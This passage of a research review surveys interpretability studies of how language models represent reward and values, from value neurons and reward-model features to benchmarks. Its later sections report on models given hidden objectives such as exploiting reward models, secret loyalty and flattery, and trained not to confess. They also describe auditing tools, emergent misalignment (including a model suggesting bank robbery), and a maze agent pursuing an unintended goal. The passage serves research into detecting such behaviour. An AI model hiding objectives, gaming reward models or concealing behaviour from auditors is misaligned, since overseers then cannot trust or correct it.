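| notices the slip and gives the right answer | 0.2 | 1 (the actual reward) | +0.8 |

The errors add up to 0.5, which is the reward of 1 minus the 0.5 that the model could expect at the start.

### Units that predict a right answer

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for both quantities inside language models. They named the units they found "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that respond to reward. Each unit is a single coordinate of the residual stream, not a neuron in an MLP block.

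To find expected reward, they trained a small two-layer network as a probe on the activations at one layer. The probe outputs a number at every token position, and training minimises its squared TD errors. Its predictions should therefore change little between positions unless the chance of success has changed, and the last prediction should match whether the answer was right. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe predicted success about as well from fewer than 1 percent of its inputs as from all of them.

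The probe didn't predict success very well before the model had written anything. Xu and colleagues measured how often it rated a problem the model would solve higher than one the model would fail, so guessing would give 0.5. At that stage the probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, while question length alone gave 0.62. In the smallest model, question length did better on both benchmarks. Part of the early signal may therefore be a rough estimate of how hard the question looks. At the end of the model's answer, the probe mostly reached above 0.8.

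Xu and colleagues got a more striking result when they set 1 percent of the coordinates in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The table shows the average results for layers 2 to 5.

| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 75.2% |
| the top 1% for predicting reward | 20.3% |
| random coordinates | 74.6% |
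| the top 1% for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| those with the largest MLP output weights | 71.6% |
| those chosen by Wanda, which combines the sizes of weights and activations | 65.8% |

The model clearly needs these coordinates to solve the problems, but the reason may not be that they predict reward. A model that lost its estimate of its own success should still solve easy problems, yet zeroing the coordinates in layer 5 reduced accuracy to 1.2 percent. The coordinates probably also carry information that the solution itself depends on.

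As a control, Xu and colleagues tested whether the same intervention affects factual recall. Setting the coordinates in layer 2 to zero reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.0 percent on MATH500, from 93.0 to 52.8 percent on the easier maths problems of GSM8K, and from 82.2 to 66.2 percent on the science questions of ARC. Accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 percent on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 percent on another.

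This shows that the model could still understand questions. But a factual answer takes a few words, whereas a maths solution can take hundreds. If the damage caused an error that ruined the answer at 0.5 percent of tokens, a 5-token answer would avoid such errors 98 percent of the time and a 200-token solution only 37 percent. Having the model copy out a long passage would be a useful extra control for length. Expected reward also applies to factual questions, because the model can get them right or wrong. The control therefore shows that the coordinates matter more for reasoning than for recall, but not that they are specific to reward.

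Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and leave two problems open. A probe trained on different answers from the model might select different coordinates. The selected coordinates may also overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, so zeroing them could simply damage the model. In layer 2, they compared their coordinates with four known kinds of unusually large or influential component. The largest drop in MATH500 accuracy from any of these was 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 from their coordinates, so those components don't explain the whole effect.

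Many of the selected coordinates also stay the same when developers train a model further. Of the coordinates in the top 1 percent for either the original Qwen model or a version trained with reinforcement learning, 28 percent were in the top 1 percent for both, compared with 0.5 percent by chance. This suggests that reinforcement learning didn't create the signal. But coordinates with large activations would probably also stay the same, so the overlap doesn't show what the probe has selected. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread before training the probe would help determine this.

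For TD errors, Xu and colleagues did rescale the activations. They restarted the model several times from the end of each paragraph of a solution and used the share of right answers as the expected reward at that point. They then trained a second probe to predict how the expected reward changed from one paragraph to the next, keeping only changes larger than 0.3. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes still averaged only 0.28 across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model.

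Still, using the probe to choose each next step from four candidates helped three models solve an average of 72.3 percent of the MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1 percent when the choice was random.

These units predict whether an answer will be correct, but that isn't evidence about whether the model would choose honesty over kindness. The novelist's question has no reference answer to score a response against, and Xu and colleagues haven't tested their method on open-ended writing, where rewards are hard to obtain.

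### What reward models respond to

Reward models are a more promising place to look for human preferences, because developers train them specifically to predict which replies people prefer. A typical reward model is a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that gives a single score, $r(x,y)$, for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers train it on pairs of replies with the Bradley–Terry loss:

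$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If "Not yet" scores 2.0 and "Yes, now" scores 0.5, the predicted probability that raters prefer "Not yet" is σ(1.5), or 82 percent. If they did prefer it, the loss is 0.20. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Like the DPO loss, this loss does not depend on the raters' reasons.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) argues that reward models represent human values more directly than the language models that developers train with them, which must also stay close to their original behaviour. The researchers used ten leading open reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a reply to a prompt about values. This search is possible only for very short replies, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token replies.

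The reward models were more sensitive to differences among high-scoring tokens than among low-scoring ones, and among positive words than among negative ones. If this holds for longer replies, preference training could teach the novelist's model a lot about which kind of praise works best and much less about how to deliver bad news. But one-word replies are so unusual that someone would need to test this on whole replies.

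*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with a sparse autoencoder built into it, so that researchers can trace each score back to a few active features. In an invented example, a reply to the novelist might gain 1.2 for clear structure and 0.9 for encouragement, and lose 0.4 for criticism. The model can be trained on ordinary preference pairs alone, without separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. Researchers still have to check that "encouragement" is the right name for the feature, and the list of contributions doesn't explain what made each feature active. The method also explains only reward models specially built this way.

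*SAFER* (2025) instead applies an SAE to a reward model's hidden activations. The researchers selected the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected replies, then kept those that GPT-4o rated most relevant to safety. They tested these features by using them to target preference data for corruption or cleaning. Success would show that the features help identify influential training pairs. Testing whether the reward model computes its scores through these features would also require removing them and scoring the same replies again.

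Features that separate high-reward text from low-reward text may track simpler properties of the text than its reward. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) divided a model's reasoning into high-reward and low-reward examples and trained an SAE on the activations. It separated the two groups with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation. A generic SAE trained without reward information scored 0.01. They attribute the 0.79 to fitting the selected examples and conclude that the groups differed mostly in the form of the solution, mainly in whether it was complete.

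Similarly, if many of the poorly rated replies to the novelist stop mid-sentence, a feature that appears to detect honesty may only detect whether a reply finishes its last sentence.

### Recovering feedback from a tuned model

After preference training, a language model's activations might also retain a record of the feedback. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to recover this record in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train three small models to continue film reviews more positively. The reward was the sum of human sentiment ratings for individual words, which ranged from −4 to +4, so the researchers knew exactly what the models should have learned.

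They then compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" to estimate how positively the model had learned to treat "great". They rewrote the activations of five MLP layers with SAEs, trained a probe to predict these distances from the result, and compared the probe's predictions with the human ratings.

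The probe got the sign right for 76 to 92 percent of words, depending on the model and on whether the word was positive or negative. But it barely recovered the order of the ratings. The best rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.093, which means that about 55 percent of word pairs were in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In one model, the probe gave "precious" a score of −0.81, although human raters had given it +2.7.

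A simpler probe did far better in models tuned with DPO on preference pairs that favored either helpful and harmless replies or toxic ones. It distinguished positive from negative examples at least 99.8 percent of the time. But a language model can represent whether a text is toxic without being trained on feedback. Running the same probe on the models before tuning would show how much the feedback added.

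Marks and colleagues also removed the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the sentiment task. This lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and made no difference in the third. They acknowledged that their method doesn't provide a mechanistic explanation.

### Learning from reward with fixed weights

A model can also learn from rewards in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024) tested this in Llama 3 70B. In one task, the model chose Left or Right to enter an "Apple" or an "Orange" state, which earned nothing. It then chose Left or Right again for a reward. To make the first choice well, it had to consider the reward for the second.

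Q-learning is a standard way to do this. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the expected reward for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and updates it with the TD error:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\delta$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, γ discounts later reward, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and going Right in the Apple state earns 10 points. After the first success, the error is 10 and the estimate for going Right rises to 5. The next time the agent enters the Apple state, the move into it earns nothing, but the error is 0 + 5 − 0 = 5. The estimate for that move rises to 2.5, so the agent becomes more likely to choose the Apple state.

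Llama did much better than chance and often found the best route. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than a version that considers only immediate rewards. Demircan and colleagues trained an SAE on each of the model's 80 blocks and looked for features that rose and fell with the Q-learner's TD errors. The best one, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Because they picked this feature from a large number, the correlation is probably somewhat too high.

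The intervention is better evidence. Setting this feature to zero made Llama significantly worse at the task and its behaviour less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature in the same block with the lowest correlation didn't make its behaviour less like Q-learning, but that feature may have been inactive most of the time, so a fairer control would have been a feature about as active as the first with no connection to TD errors.

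Similar signals appeared in a task without reward. Llama read a random walk through 15 named points, grouped into three clusters, and had to predict the next point. Some features tracked the TD errors of a learner that predicts which points lie further ahead, with a correlation of up to 0.60. The best correlation with ordinary surprise at the next point was 0.18. Zeroing the feature that best matched the TD errors lowered Llama's prediction accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent.

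A TD signal can help a model predict what comes next even when nothing in the task is good or bad, so finding one is no evidence that the model has a goal of its own. Demircan and colleagues also trained separate SAEs for each task, studied only one model in detail, and don't know which attention heads and other components compute the signal.

In the novelist's conversation, her reactions could take the place of points. If she thanks the model each time it is frank, it might become franker through a similar process. But it would be learning what she rewards, and she might also thank it for praise she later wishes it hadn't given.

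### Preference Heads

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that carry a user's preferences from earlier texts into new ones. They gave the model a task $x$, such as writing a headline, and a profile $u$ based on the user's history. They then removed one head at a time and measured how much this raised the loss on the user's real text $y^*$:

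$$\text{PCS}(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\text{model without }h;\,x,u,y^*)-\mathcal{L}(\text{model};\,x,u,y^*)\big]$$

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token. They called the heads with the highest scores "Preference Heads".

The score doesn't separate a user's preferences from general writing ability. Suppose removing a head raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.3 with the profile, and from 2.2 to 2.5 without it. The head has a score of 0.3, but it helps just as much without the profile. Subtracting the second increase from the first would correctly give zero. Using another person's profile would be an even better comparison, because the prompt would keep the same form and length.

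Most pairs of users had almost no heads in common. This is some evidence that the score doesn't find only general writing heads, which should matter for every user. But a head that helps with sports vocabulary could matter only for sports writers even if it doesn't use their profiles, and scores based on too few texts could also differ by chance. A researcher could check for chance by splitting each user's texts in half and finding the heads separately for each half. If a user's two sets of heads overlap no more than the sets of two different users, the differences between users are mostly noise.

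To strengthen the effect of the heads, Zhang and colleagues ran the model with and without them and exaggerated the difference in its token scores:

$$\tilde\ell=(1+\gamma)\,\ell_{\text{with}}-\gamma\,\ell_{\text{without}}$$

If a word scores 3 with the heads and 2 without them, and γ is 1, its new score is 4.

The results were mixed. With Qwen2-7B, the method tagged films with 39 percent accuracy, compared with 24 percent for the best alternative. On scholarly titles, it came last of the four methods in all three models and on every measure. Human judges compared headlines in 100 cases and thought the method's headline matched the user's profile better in 40 percent of them, compared with 34 percent for a method that strengthens the influence of the whole context. With so few cases, this difference could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 also rated the method's headlines higher, but they improved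 more in relevance than in fit with the user's preferences. This again suggests that some of the heads help with the task in general.

Even a head that carries a user's preferences may carry only her preferences about style or topics. A model could learn from the novelist's old emails to use short sentences and mention ferries without learning whether she wants candour.

### Inferring values from what someone does

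A value-inferring circuit would have to work backwards from a person's behaviour to the priorities that could explain it. For a candidate value $v$ and an observed behaviour $b$, the calculation is

$$P(v\mid b,\text{situation})\propto P(v)\;P(b\mid v,\text{situation})$$

Suppose the model initially assigns equal probability to the novelist wanting candour and wanting reassurance, and then reads that she left her overly kind writing group. If 40 percent of people who want candour would leave such a group, and 10 percent of people who want reassurance would, the probability that she wants candour rises from 50 to 80 percent.

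The circuit would have to account for the situation as well as the behaviour. If the group had moved to another city, both kinds of people would be equally likely to leave, so the probability should stay at 50 percent. The circuit would also have to allow for mistaken beliefs, since someone who hires a harsh editor expecting a gentle one hasn't shown that she wants harshness.

Inferring a trait is an easier task. A model might infer from the novelist's messages that she is a retired teacher and write to her as people usually write to retired teachers. This could make its replies fit her better on average, but it would treat every retired teacher alike. To test whether a model also learns individual preferences, a researcher could describe two retired teachers who made opposite choices in the same situation and see whether the model treats them differently.

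The studies above provide evidence for parts of this process, but they don't connect them:

| What the circuit must do | Closest evidence | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| update an estimate as new evidence arrives | TD features in Llama, which affect its choices | the same for a person's priorities instead of points in the prompt |
| keep information about a particular user | Preference Heads | that the heads carry her values and not only her style or topics |
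| compare her choice with the alternatives she had | none of these studies tests it | the whole step |
| use the result to choose a reply | directions that shift the values a model expresses | that inferences about her change the activations along those directions |

In one of Demircan and colleagues' experiments, Llama read the moves and rewards of a Q-learning agent crossing a five-by-five grid, then predicted the agent's next moves. The predictions were worse when the rewards were random, so the model was using the rewards to predict the agent's behaviour. This comes close to the missing step, but inferring values would mean working in the opposite direction, from the behaviour to the rewards.

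A researcher could test this by hiding the rewards, letting the agents head for different squares, and then asking the model which way an agent would go from a starting point not shown in the prompt. If the model answers correctly, the researcher can look for features that represent the agent's goal and swap them between two prompts in which the agents have different goals. The predicted moves should change to match the swapped goals.

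For the novelist, the two conversations would differ only in why she left her writing group. In the first, its members praised everything, and in the second, the group moved away. The researcher would take the activations that carry the model's guess about what she wants in the first conversation and patch them into the second. If that guess influences the reply, "Not yet" should become more likely, even though the verdict on her ending is the same in both.

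## Testing the search on models with a known value

A researcher who has found forty honesty components in the novelist's model can't check whether they are the right ones, because nobody knows how the model really arrives at "Not yet". But she can test her methods on a network whose mechanism or values she already knows. If they miss something known to be there, she should distrust them elsewhere. Even if they find it, she still has to ask whether it was easier to find than honesty would be.

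### Circuits that researchers built in

The most controlled test uses a network compiled from code, like the tiny transformers on which Miller and colleagues tested faithfulness scores. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. But compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition, according to *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). A search method might therefore succeed on them just by finding the few nonzero parts.

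Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a part of the network. During training, they replaced a part's activation with its activation on another input, made the same swap in the algorithm, and penalised any difference between the two outputs.

This alone doesn't determine the circuit, because the rest of the network may also take part. Suppose the algorithm computes 3*x* + 2 and the assigned part computes it correctly, but two other parts add *x* and subtract *x*. The output is right, and it stays right when researchers swap the assigned part's activation. But if they run the network on 1 and give the part that adds *x* its activation from a run on 4, the output is 8 instead of 5. Gupta and colleagues' training also makes swaps like this one and penalises any change in the output.

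On 16 of these models, ACDC identified the true connections significantly better than every other method except EAP-IG. Plain attribution patching did poorly, but it may do better on ordinary networks. These models had unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until they passed every swap test perfectly. Even these circuits aren't known perfectly, since setting parts outside them to zero could still change the output. The models are also tiny, and each carries out only one algorithm.

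### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods mainly on ordinary language models: GPT-2 small and three newer ones with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were the indirect object task, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

These models have no known circuits, so the benchmark scores each method by the faithfulness of its circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

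$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR is higher for methods that find parts that help with the task. CMD measures how much the circuits' behavior differs from the full model's, so lower is better. If a method's circuits reach 120 percent of the full model's performance at half the sizes and 80 percent at the other half, its CPR is 1.0, the same as if every circuit matched the full model, but its CMD is 0.2.

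The table gives some of the CMD scores.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG did best on average in the benchmark, much better than in the earlier comparison, where its circuits recovered at most 15 percent of larger models' accuracy. But the two studies used different measures, and the benchmark's main comparison leaves out ACDC, which did best in the earlier one. In Llama, attribution patching and EAP-IG both did much worse on the harder science questions than on arithmetic.

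Patching every connection should be the most exact method, and it performed best on GPT-2 small. But on a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to do the same task with a known circuit, it ranked true connections below false ones more often than not. They suggest that it was run on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. A researcher who had tested it only on GPT-2 small would have trusted it too much.

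The benchmark also tests methods for finding a single variable inside a model, such as the carried digit in an addition. For 17 + 25, the carried digit is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. If a researcher has found where the model stores this digit, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

Distributed alignment search, which learns directions by training on swaps like this one, worked best overall. It reliably located where the models represented the answer to the easier science questions, and swaps in the best layer of Llama worked 99 percent of the time. SAE features did no better than plain neurons. The carried digit was much harder to find, and swaps worked at most 65 percent of the time in Llama and 44 percent in Gemma. The models may not carry digits the way children learn to, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's parallel paths for 36 + 59 also suggest.

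Distributed alignment search has an advantage because researchers specify which variable to look for. None of the tasks involves a value, and researchers can't specify a value that nobody planted or suspects.

### A small model of moral choices

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a transformer on human judgements about values from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. The model has two layers and about 104,000 parameters. Its input is the number of characters of each of 23 kinds, such as doctors, criminals or cats, on each side of the dilemma. It predicted people's choices with 77 percent accuracy.

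It learned a clear ranking of characters. The presence of a pregnant woman on one side raised the model's preference for saving that side by 12 percentage points, and a criminal lowered it by 10. Goel and colleagues then looked for where these biases arise, scoring each attention head by

$$\text{importance} = \text{Var}(\alpha)\cdot|\text{Corr}(\alpha,b)|$$

where α is the head's attention weight and *b* measures the bias in the decision. The bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, and the bias for humans over animals mostly in the second.

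This score is only a correlation. A head that attends to criminals whenever they are present will get a high score even if other parts of the model determine how their presence affects the output. Goel and colleagues suggest holding that head's attention fixed to reduce the bias, which would be a good test of its role, but they don't report trying it.

They did intervene on 45 of the 256 MLP neurons in the second layer. They had inferred a moral weight for each character from the model's own choices, and used these weights to label which side of a dilemma the model should prefer. A simple classifier could predict this label from the 45 neurons' output about 95 percent of the time, but removing the neurons lowered the model's agreement with the labels only from 92.1 to 90.8 percent. Always guessing the more common side would give 77.7 percent, so removing the neurons eliminated about 8 percent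 of the model's advantage over guessing.

Removing random neurons had almost no effect, so the 45 neurons do contribute something. Most of the ranking must reach the decision in other ways, or other parts of the model must compensate when these neurons are removed. If a method finds so little of the mechanism in a two-layer model, reading honesty from the novelist's model with similar accuracy would be weak evidence of having found its honesty circuit.

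### An agent that learned the wrong goal

The Moral Machine model learned roughly what its developers wanted, but the agent studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) did not. Other researchers had trained it with reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the top-right corner region. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. This agent is especially relevant to a search for unplanned values because nobody had planted a preference for the corner.

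Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. They could predict its choice 82.4 percent of the time using just three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths separated. The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for path length, so seeing cheese nearby seems to make the agent more likely to pursue it.

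About halfway through the network, 128 channels each hold a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By looking at these grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations of these channels with those from other mazes:

- if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 percent of mazes;
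- if the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11 percent.

Setting a single activation to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for locations far from the agent's usual route to the corner. Setting an activation in all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must contain other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the researchers didn't find.

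These channels may represent the cheese's location without driving the agent to seek it. Subtracting the change in activations caused by the cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the agent, and adding that change didn't make the agent seek the cheese more strongly.

The 11 channels also belong to the intended goal. For the unintended goal, Mini and colleagues found a direction that made the agent more likely to head for the corner when they added it. Subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there, so they hadn't found the normal cause of this behavior. They discovered the unintended goal by watching the agent, before they looked inside the network.

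Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals that depend on context, which fits shard theory. Turner, who helped develop the theory, supervised the work, but over a dozen other agents with different training regions showed a mostly similar pattern of behaviour.

One researcher tried to find an agent's objective more directly by training the agent on one reward, training it further on another, and treating the change in its weights as the change in its objective. This failed, and the researcher later judged that the approach hadn't been thought through. The extra training can also change the agent's habits and its model of the environment, which hides any change in the objective. A variant that reversed the weight change didn't give the agent the opposite inclination.

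The researcher suggested training copies of the agent on many different rewards and averaging the changes, so that some of the side effects cancel out. This works only if the agent has an objective, and it may have only a collection of habits. The same problem arises when someone compares the novelist's model before and after preference training and treats the difference as the model's honesty.

### Auditing models with hidden objectives

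In March 2025, Anthropic published an audit of a language model that some of the company's researchers had given a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from the reward models used in training, including by exploiting their flaws. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues note in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that some of the teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

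This is a much harder test than finding a known variable, because the teams didn't know what to look for. But the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show that examining the weights was necessary. They also knew they were deliberately auditing one model, which gave them a good reason to keep looking.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the audit into a repeatable test. They trained 56 copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half of the copies learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods.

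An AI agent audited each model 16 times with different sets of tools, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
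| Conversation, plus many replies whose opening words are already written | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use a second AI model to write varied prompts and need no access to activations. Tools that examine or change activations helped with some models, but SAEs added little for any type of model. Steering towards honesty made the audits less successful, even though the steering direction came from comparing honest with dishonest replies. That direction may represent something other than willingness to reveal a secret, or steering may have damaged the replies.

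Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, because the agent didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more skilled investigator might therefore learn more from the same SAE.

All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so these success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. A researcher auditing the novelist's model needs to know this false positive rate, because she can't assume that the model has a hidden behaviour.

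### A broad disposition from narrow training

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car repair. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

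To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from its middle layer. They then took these steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activation before and after the narrow training.
2. They selected 1,000 features whose activation had increased.
3. They steered the original model with each one, keeping incoherent replies to at most 10 percent.
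4. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

Subtracting these features from misaligned models reduced the misalignment. The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Other features are active on sarcasm. They suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters during pretraining. They think training on bad advice then strengthened this imitation, because it makes bad advice more likely, and so also brought out the characters' other bad habits.

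In their tests, the change in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The activity also increased when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. This is some of the best evidence that looking inside a model can reveal a disposition before it appears in behaviour. But the researchers had chosen the feature using models they already knew to be misaligned.

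They partly removed this advantage by ranking the features only on the training data, without the questions that revealed the misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still among the top 100. Someone reading through those 100 might have become suspicious, but would also have had to judge the other 96.

Soligo and colleagues used a simpler method in 2025, which Wang and colleagues describe as computing a difference-in-means direction from misaligned and aligned replies. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them more aligned. In 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended the SAE approach to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 percent of its replies misaligned.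 They also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

These results don't show which components read or write the features. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested attention heads in three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on a different kind of bad advice (medical, financial or extreme-sports). They copied one head's output at a time from a misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original towards a misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions. If each top five were drawn at random from the 368 heads tested, all three would share about 0.001 heads on average.

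They then gave each misaligned model its five top heads' original outputs back while it wrote replies to nine prompts.

| Training data | Misaligned replies | With the original outputs of the top five heads | With the original outputs of five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replies didn't become less coherent, so the heads seem to contribute to the misalignment. The overlap between the three versions is less impressive than it looks, because all three started from the same model and Haseeb and Tahir calculated every direction from the same replies, generated by the medical version. The appendix also lists the same random seed for all three training runs. Haseeb and Tahir don't claim that the heads form a complete or minimal circuit, and their method doesn't trace the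 connections between them.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable emergent misalignment is. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but the paper attributes this largely to differences in reply length. With length controlled, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The paper also reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs. Wang and colleagues had also removed nearly all misalignment with about 120 examples of good code, so reply length is worth checking there too.

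Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the same replies get substantially different scores depending on the judge or the threshold, and that the scores don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. A feature that controls one judge's score could therefore represent only part of what the training changed.

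### Are planted dispositions too easy to find?

Even if all these results hold, the methods might not find a value that a model acquired in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues raise much of this objection themselves. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could recognise it easily, and the training was brief and narrow. They expected misalignment to be one of the most prominent changes inside the model. Ordinary post-training, by contrast, changes many things at once, and values can shift at several stages.

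*AuditBench* provides direct evidence for the objection, because its models learned the same 14 behaviours in different ways. Audits that had the model continue raw text succeeded on up to 87 percent of the models trained on documents. This method helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all with those that had also had the stronger training against confessing. If the way researchers plant a behaviour matters this much, success with planted behaviours is a poor guide to values that nobody planted. Preference training seems closer to learning from conversations than from documents, so the results for models trained on conversations are probably more relevant.

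The evidence on emergent misalignment weakens one part of the objection. If narrow training mainly makes existing characters more active, the disposition isn't artificial, even though the training is. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations from before the narrow training could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards, which suggests that the result depends on something already in the model. Ordinary preference training also seems mostly to rebalance existing mechanisms, so the two kinds of training may differ more in how large and concentrated their changes are than in what kind of change they make.

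Diluting the bad examples is a fair test of that difference. The method still detected the toxic persona when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, but that was 300 bad examples in a short training run of 6,000. Nobody has shown that the method would work with 300 bad examples among millions of ordinary ones, spread over several stages of training.

The maze agent is an even better test, because its preference for the corner came from ordinary training on a flawed set of mazes. The researchers could predict when the agent would go there and partly steer it, but they didn't find the whole mechanism, even though the network has only 3.5 million parameters. This suggests the objection is largely right about full circuits, even if single features are easier to find.

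A researcher could measure how much easier it is to find planted values than values learned from ordinary preference data. She could train one copy of a model on documents that describe it as a flatterer, a second on flattering conversations, and a third on ordinary preference pairs from raters who like praise. A fourth copy would get the same amount of training with no flattery in it. A colleague who didn't know which copy was which would then search all four. If he finds flattery only in the first two, his method detects the planting better than the value. If he also finds it in the fourth, he should check whether the original model already flattered people before he calls the result a false alarm.
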